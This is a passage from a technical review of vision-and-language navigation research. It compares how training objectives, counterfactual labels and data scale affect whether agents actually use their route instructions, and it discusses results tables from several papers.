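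The estimate assumes that ambiguity causes the failures, which a correlation can't establish. Long routes through complicated buildings are probably harder both to describe and to follow. But ambiguity is a plausible cause, since in Zhao and colleagues' study, people following human-written R2R instructions also got lost in about a quarter of attempts. When the text fits two doors equally well, an agent has to guess from patterns it learned in training. Some apparent failures of grounding may therefore be caused by unclear test instructions, and more training data can't supply information that an instruction leaves out.

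Wang, Fang and colleagues' solution, StereoNav, gives the agent more information by drawing a red dot on the camera images to show where the goal is. It reached a 72.8% success rate on R2R-CE after training on R2R and RxR, and 81.1% with more data, including ScaleVLN. These scores aren't comparable with those of agents that get only the text instructions. The 8-point gain from more data seems to conflict with the paper's argument that larger training sets now bring diminishing returns.

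The dot may have become a shortcut. When the researchers moved it by an average of 2 metres, the success rate of the version trained on R2R and RxR fell from 72.8% to 50.6%, below the 56.9% that StreamVLN reaches without a dot. Oracle success fell only from 76.6% to 71.5%, so the agent still got close to the goal but often stopped in the wrong place. The instruction still described where to stop, but the agent seems to have relied more on the dot than on the text.

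## Direct comparisons of grounding methods with data alone

To find out how to train a better agent, researchers have to change the grounding method while keeping the agent, the buildings and the tests the same, because a low score on a benchmark where guessing fails doesn't show which training would help. Few experiments make this comparison, and most of those that do measure only whether the agent reaches more goals.

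### Three ways to retrain VLN-BERT

Hahn and colleagues found that VLN-BERT, which ranks complete paths, relied almost entirely on nouns, so they retrained it in three ways to make it use directions.

During fine-tuning, VLN-BERT learns to score the correct path above wrong ones. In one version, Hahn and colleagues added wrong paths made by shuffling the images of the correct path. A shuffled path contains the same objects and rooms, such as a piano or a kitchen, so a model that only looks for the instruction's nouns can't tell it from the correct path.

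Another version combined the shuffled paths with a loss on spatial words. In an earlier stage of training, VLN-BERT learns to fill in randomly masked words. Nouns make up 28% of the words in R2R's instructions, but "left" and "right" together make up only 7%, so the model gets far less practice with directions. The researchers ended this stage with ten additional passes over the data, in which they masked every occurrence of 13 spatial words, such as "left", "past" and "through", and no other words. The model then had to infer the direction of a turn from the path.

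For the last version, a program wrote instructions for 6,000 new routes in R2R's training buildings, using only the coordinates of the viewpoints. It wrote "turn left" or "turn right" for changes of direction above 30 degrees, gave distances in metres and mentioned stairs when the height changed. One instruction reads "Go forward and walk 3 meters. Turn right, and walk one meter. Stop." The instructions give the model no objects to match, so it should have to learn from the directions.

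Hahn and colleagues also retrained the standard model, with the same starting weights, settings and hardware. These are the results in R2R's unseen buildings, with the text blanked only at test time for the no-instruction score:

| Training | SR | No-instruction score | Instruction gain | SR, left and right swapped | Change from swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.9% | 30.2% | 25.7 | 56.1% | +0.2 |
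| Shuffled paths | 59.0% | 29.0% | 30.0 | 56.4% | −2.6 |
| Shuffled paths and spatial words | 60.6% | 31.9% | 28.7 | 57.4% | −3.2 |
| 6,000 templates | 54.5% | 25.7% | 28.8 | 54.0% | −0.5 |

All three methods raised the instruction gain, and the templates raised it as much as the two objectives together. In the swap test, however, only the models trained with shuffled paths lost more than a point when the directions were wrong, so the templates hardly changed how the model used "left" and "right".

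The template model's gain rose because its no-instruction score fell by 4.5 points, while its normal SR fell by only 1.4. The rise may just reflect worse handling of blank text. The gain also includes the benefit of nouns, whereas the swap test covers only the two words the templates were meant to teach.

Even the model trained with both objectives kept about 95% of its successes when every "left" and "right" was wrong. Recurrent VLN-BERT, which chooses one step at a time and used none of these methods, lost 16 points in the same test. Hahn and colleagues found that 93% of the turns on the unseen validation routes offered at least one other way to go, so the buildings themselves don't explain why path-ranking models are so insensitive to these words.

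### Where the extra successes came from

The model trained with both objectives had an SR 4.7 points above the standard model's. Its lead was 4.9 points when "left" and "right" were masked, which suggests that the improvement did not come from using those words. Masking all 13 spatial words reduced the lead to 3.4 points, so words such as "past" and "through" may account for a small part of the improvement.

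The rest probably came from checking the order of landmarks, which is what the shuffled paths reward. This is a real use of the instruction, since "pass the piano and stop in the kitchen" describes a different route from "leave the kitchen and stop at the piano". But it didn't make the model less dependent on nouns. Masking them cost the standard model 12.2 points and the model trained with both objectives 17.3. (The published SR with verbs masked is identical to the one with nouns masked for this model, 43.34%. Masking verbs cost the other three versions less than a point, so the verb figure may be a misprint.)

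The contribution of the spatial-word loss is uncertain because Hahn and colleagues never tested it alone on VLN-BERT. When they added it to the shuffled paths, the drop caused by swapping increased only slightly, from 2.6 to 3.2 points. On Recurrent VLN-BERT, the loss alone improved SR by less than 0.1 points. Shuffling doesn't apply to that agent because it has no complete paths to rank.

There is also reason to be cautious about the SR gains. The retrained standard model scored 3.4 points below the published VLN-BERT, which Hahn and colleagues attribute to different devices and driver versions. Shuffling raised SR by 3.1 points on the same hardware, which makes this comparison fairer than one with the published model. But if such differences alone can move SR this much, a three-point gain from one training run is not very reliable.

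### Six thousand templates in the same buildings

In the template experiment, the objectives clearly outperformed the added data, but this is little evidence about the effect of scale. The new routes were all in R2R's 61 training buildings, while ScaleVLN has about 800 times as many examples in more than 1,200 other buildings. The templates also lack landmarks, so they are a different kind of instruction from those people write.

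The templates raised SR in seen buildings from 66.7% to 68.0% but lowered it in unseen ones, which suggests that they encouraged memorisation. Training with both objectives instead lowered SR in seen buildings to 64.9% and raised it in unseen ones. Wang and colleagues had also found that keeping PREVALENT's extra routes in the same 61 buildings during fine-tuning hurt performance in unseen buildings.

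Hahn and colleagues think the reliance on nouns comes from having too few training buildings. As support, they report that performance improved when the templates increased the number of training routes from 4,675 to about 11,000, but their results show this only in seen buildings. Recurrent VLN-BERT did gain about 1.5 points from the templates, but neither experiment added a building. Generating the same direction-heavy instructions in HM3D's buildings, which they suggest for future work, would be a much better test of their explanation.

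### Labels for turns the robot didn't take

The CAST experiments of Glossop and colleagues provide a clearer comparison, and they used real robots. The original robot recordings had no text, so Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote ordinary labels describing the routes the robots took, then removed those that contradicted the recorded motion. It also wrote the counterfactual labels for decision points such as a sharp change in the robot's heading. The small command-following policy supplied the next eight steps of motion for each counterfactual label. The navigation VLA was trained on both kinds of label.

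The recordings contain no images of the places the robot would have reached after an alternative turn. The VLA can therefore learn to start turning toward a door, but it is not trained on images of the door getting closer after that turn.

Gemini wrote 320,000 ordinary labels for 65,000 recordings. After filtering, 65,000 labels on 16,000 recordings remained, along with 86,000 counterfactual endings. The judges rated about 60% of the ordinary labels as accurate, compared with 70% of the counterfactual ones. An accurate label had to describe the objects, the motion and the relation between the two correctly, and errors in the relation were the most common. A label might describe the robot as following a path toward a building when it had left the path to get there.

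Glossop and colleagues compared this VLA with an otherwise identical one trained only on the ordinary labels. They gave both robots 27 tasks in an office hallway, a kitchen area and a park, with five trials per task:

| Type of task | Ordinary labels | With counterfactual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 7 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Keep moving along or between things | 2 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Move relative to an object | 14 of 45 | 17 of 45 |
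| All | 23 of 135 | 68 of 135 |

The paper reports an improvement of 27 percentage points, but its results for individual tasks, summed in the table, give 33. Either difference is far too large to be due to chance. Glossop and colleagues describe the VLA without counterfactual labels as navigating well but largely ignoring language. It succeeded mainly on tasks where avoiding collisions was enough, such as driving between rows of chairs.

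The indoor object tasks are the most convincing because the objects stood on opposite sides ahead of the robot, so a robot that always drove the same way would often reach the wrong one. The VLA with counterfactual labels reached the right object in 21 of 30 trials, and the VLA without them did so in 5 of 30.

The results are less favorable to counterfactual labels on the six left-and-right tasks, in which the robot had to pass a chair, a pole or a pillar on the left or on the right. The VLA with counterfactual labels succeeded in 13 of 30 trials and the VLA without them in 12, so the labels didn't reliably teach the difference between left and right. The VLA without them passed the pillar correctly in all ten trials, five on each side. A robot that ignored the words and always started in the same way couldn't have done this, so that VLA did not ignore language in every task.

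### Was it the extra data?

The VLA with counterfactual labels had more than twice as many labelled examples as the one without. Glossop and colleagues don't report a version with the same number of extra ordinary labels, so the navigation trials can't fully separate the effect of the new endings from that of more data. Ordinary labels would have helped less according to the mutual information argument, because they describe only the route the robot took.

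Other comparisons make it unlikely that a stronger model explains the improvement. A smaller network trained on the same counterfactual data succeeded in 44 of 135 trials, almost twice as many as the large VLA trained on ordinary labels. When the small policy skipped the additional training and a general-purpose vision-language model chose its commands as the robot drove, the system succeeded in only 26 trials. The vision-language model's knowledge evidently helped much more when it went into the training data.

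The experiment with a robot arm comes closest to the missing control. Glossop and colleagues generated 500,000 counterfactual instructions and actions for 60,000 recordings of an arm moving objects. They then compared a VLA trained on them with a standard one on six tasks, with and without distractor objects on the table:

| Scene | Standard VLA | With counterfactual labels |
|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 32 of 60 | 35 of 60 |
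| Distractors | 19 of 60 | 32 of 60 |

Without distractors, the scene shows the robot what to do. If the new labels had helped simply as more training data, the robot should have improved there too, but it gained only three successes. It gained 13 when the scene allowed several tasks and the robot needed the instruction to choose. (The paper prints the last total as 35, but the results for individual tasks add up to 32.)

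With distractors present, the standard VLA put the mushroom on the plate in 8 of 10 trials but never in the pot or on the cloth. It could have done this by preferring the plate regardless of the instruction, although Glossop and colleagues also saw it switch back and forth between targets. The VLA with counterfactual labels succeeded 4, 8 and 2 times in the three tasks. Ten trials per task are too few to trust the individual figures. For example, this VLA put the mushroom in the pot more often with distractors than without, which probably isn't a real effect.

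CAST relies on a model to generate hundreds of thousands of instructions, many of them wrong, so it doesn't show that grounding methods work without large-scale data. Its advantage comes from prompting that model for a different kind of instruction, one that makes a second action correct for the same view.

In a hallway test, the navigation VLA succeeded in 63% of trials, but in only 37% when someone walked in front of it. It often avoided the person and then failed to return to its task. Glossop and colleagues suggest this could be due to slow inference or the lack of images from the alternative routes.

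### Predicting masked words with millions of routes

If large datasets already taught agents to use instructions, additional training objectives should make little difference on top of them. ScaleVLN's pretraining experiment allows a limited check. Wang and colleagues kept the data and the agent the same and changed only the tasks used in pretraining. Every version then fine-tuned on R2R:

| Pretraining tasks | SR, seen | SR, unseen | SPL, unseen |
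|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 62.6% | 51.3% |
| Predict masked words | 74.9% | 69.1% | 57.5% |
| Predict the next action | 80.6% | 74.2% | 65.4% |
| Both | 79.2% | 76.6% | 67.7% |
| Both, and label masked image regions | 81.9% | 75.8% | 66.6% |

Pretraining on masked word prediction alone raised SR in unseen buildings by 6.5 points, although the agent practised no actions during that pretraining. Adding masked word prediction to action prediction raised SR by 2.4 points, about two thirds of the 3.7 points the same agent loses when all the HM3D buildings and routes are removed. The addition also slightly reduced SR in seen buildings, as Hahn and colleagues' objectives did, and narrowed the gap between seen and unseen buildings from 6.4 points to 2.7.

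The experiment shows that the training objective still mattered with a large dataset, but not that the agent relied more on its instructions. To fill in "turn ___ at the top of the stairs", the agent needs to know how the path continues, so the task can connect words with the route. But the agent can fill in many gaps from the neighbouring words alone, especially because ScaleVLN's instructions have a tiny vocabulary. The task may also just make the agent better at recognising rooms.

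Wang and colleagues report no test with blank or altered instructions for any of the five versions. The ratio of SPL to SR was 0.88 both with and without word prediction, so the additional successes did not come with more direct paths.

Labelling masked image regions lowered SR by 0.8 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that an agent trained on so much visual data already learns good image features and the additional task only adds noise. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but an auxiliary task designed for small datasets won't necessarily help with a large one.

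### Keeping track of the instruction

Another group of objectives trains an agent to estimate how much of its instruction it has carried out. Kamath and colleagues included one when they trained MARVAL on 4.2 million pairs. At each step, the agent predicts how much of the route it has completed, as one of 20 classes. They justified this by citing earlier work in which progress prediction improved grounding, but they didn't train a version without it, so MARVAL's results don't measure what the objective adds at that scale.

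An agent can also predict its progress without reading the instruction. Routes in the Gibson buildings average about seven steps and never exceed 16, so counting steps gives a rough estimate. In *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the related objection that distance to the goal is a poor measure of progress through the text. One sentence of an instruction may cover a long corridor and the next a single turn.

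Their system, VLN-AIEP, has no progress labels. Instead, it compares the path so far with the instruction and weakens the words that seem to have been carried out. If aᵢⱼ is the attention from point j on the path to word i, then the word's executed score and its new representation are

sᵢ = min(1, Σⱼ aᵢⱼ)

xᵢ′ = (1 − sᵢ) · xᵢ

where xᵢ is the word's original representation. If the words "turn left" have a score of 0.9 after the agent turns, only a tenth of their representation remains. The agent is then less likely to turn left again. A second calculation subtracts from each word whatever matches the path, and the network combines the two results. It compares possible next moves only with this weakened instruction, so errors in the progress estimate lead to wrong moves and raise the ordinary navigation loss.

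This fully counts as a grounding method because choosing the correct action depends on matching parts of the text to parts of the route. Adding it raised the success rate in R2R's unseen buildings from 74.2% to 76.4%. When the researchers forced the agent to make some wrong moves, the success rate fell by 0.9 points with the method and 1.9 without it. In two worked examples, the weight on each sentence of the instructions fell after the agent carried it out.

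Huang and colleagues also pretrained the agent to predict masked landmark words as well as random ones. The success rate was 72.3% without this objective and 76.4% with it. The 4.1-point difference may overstate the objective's value, because an agent with no landmark features reached 74.0%. Some of the improvement could come from teaching the agent to handle landmark features that otherwise lower its success rate.

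The RxR results suggest that reaching more goals still doesn't mean following the route more closely. VLN-AIEP reached 74.5% SR in unseen buildings, compared with 72.8% for PRET, the agent whose training it follows. But its average path match on successful episodes (sDTW divided by SR) was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for PRET. As with SRDF, harder routes may explain the lower average, but this comparison provides no evidence of closer route-following.

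For R2R, these experiments used older augmented data rather than ScaleVLN. The complete system reached 77% on R2R, less than the 79% that Wang and colleagues obtained with ScaleVLN and no progress estimation. Nobody appears to have tested whether combining ScaleVLN with progress estimation gives a larger improvement than either alone.

*NavHint* (Zhang, Guo and Kordjamshidi, 2024) added more explicit supervision to two older agents. At each step, the agent has to state which part of the instruction applies, which landmarks are missing, which are visible in several directions, and what distinguishes the view it has chosen. This raised SR from 67% to 69% and nDTW from 0.69 to 0.72 on an improved version of Recurrent VLN-BERT. On the EnvDrop agent, SR stayed at 55%, but nDTW rose from 0.58 to 0.60, as one would expect if the agent attended more to the route. However, the changes are small, and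 on R2R better guessing could also raise nDTW.

### Fewer examples, more explanation

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare their system, *ReflectVLN*, with one trained on ScaleVLN. ReflectVLN uses two models. The first turns the instruction into a short description of the next subtask, and the second carries out that subtask. The second also signals when it has finished or gone off course, and the first then generates a new description. For training, the researchers let an early version navigate, collected its failures and had an expert with access to the map work out how to recover. A vision-language model then explained each correction.

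This added about 100,000 examples to 1.5 million from R2R-CE and RxR-CE. DualVLN, the rival system, has a larger model and about 12 million examples, including ScaleVLN. The results in unseen buildings were mixed:

| System | Training examples | SR, R2R-CE | SR, RxR-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualVLN | about 12 million | 64.3% | 61.4% |
| ReflectVLN | about 1.6 million | 62.8% | 66.0% |

ReflectVLN may lead on RxR-CE because explicit subtasks help with long instructions, as Wang, Yang and colleagues argue. But 1.3 million of its training examples come from RxR-CE and only 0.2 million from R2R-CE, so more relevant training data may also explain the lead. The two systems differ in almost every other respect, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either the smaller dataset or the explanations.

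The paper's ablations don't isolate the effect of the explanations. The largest gain, from 52.8% to 60.0% on R2R-CE, came from making the model predict a rough future route before choosing its next movements. An agent could get better at predicting routes by learning how buildings are laid out. Replacing the two models with a single larger one lowered SR from 62.8% to 57.3%, but this changed both the model's size and how it handled the instruction.

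### Rewarding success on top of ScaleVLN

The recent paper *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation*, by Li, Wan and colleagues, starts from a ScaleVLN agent and continues its training with reinforcement learning. The method has no objective aimed at language, which makes it useful for judging the gains from other methods. The agent makes eight attempts at each instruction. Each attempt gets a reward for stopping close to the goal, minus a penalty for detours, and training compares the result with the group's average. If three attempts earn 1 and five earn 0, the average is 0.375, so the successful attempts count as +0.625 and the failures as −0.375. This makes the agent more likely to repeat the moves that worked.

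The reward does not depend on whether the agent follows the route described in the text. Reading the instruction still helps when the agent needs it to find the goal, but an agent that guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that reads.

This training raised the agent's SR in R2R's unseen buildings from 79.4% to 81.9%, averaged over three runs. The 2.5-point gain is close to the 2.4 points from predicting masked words in ScaleVLN and the 2.3 from VLN-AIEP's progress estimation. An improvement of this size is therefore not by itself evidence of better grounding, even when the method was designed to improve grounding.

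Li and colleagues also forced both agents to make their least likely move at each of the first few steps and then let them continue normally:

| Forced moves | SR, ScaleVLN | SR, with reinforcement learning | SPL, ScaleVLN | SPL, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.4% | 81.9% | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| 1 | 74.8% | 77.4% | 59.1% | 67.0% |
| 2 | 75.7% | 76.5% | 54.3% | 65.1% |
| 3 | 74.2% | 75.4% | 47.8% | 62.7% |

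They describe the result as much greater robustness, which is true of SPL. After three forced moves, the lead of the agent trained with reinforcement learning grew from 2.7 to 14.9 points in SPL but shrank from 2.5 to 1.2 points in SR. Its advantage was mostly that it recovered by a shorter path, which the detour penalty encourages.

The ScaleVLN agent still succeeded in 74% of episodes after three forced bad moves, when the opening sentences of the instruction no longer described its surroundings. It may have returned to the described route or searched for a place that matched the last sentence. An agent with a good exploration prior might also have found some of the goals without any text. Repeating the forced moves with blank instructions, and again with only the opening sentences removed, would help separate these explanations.
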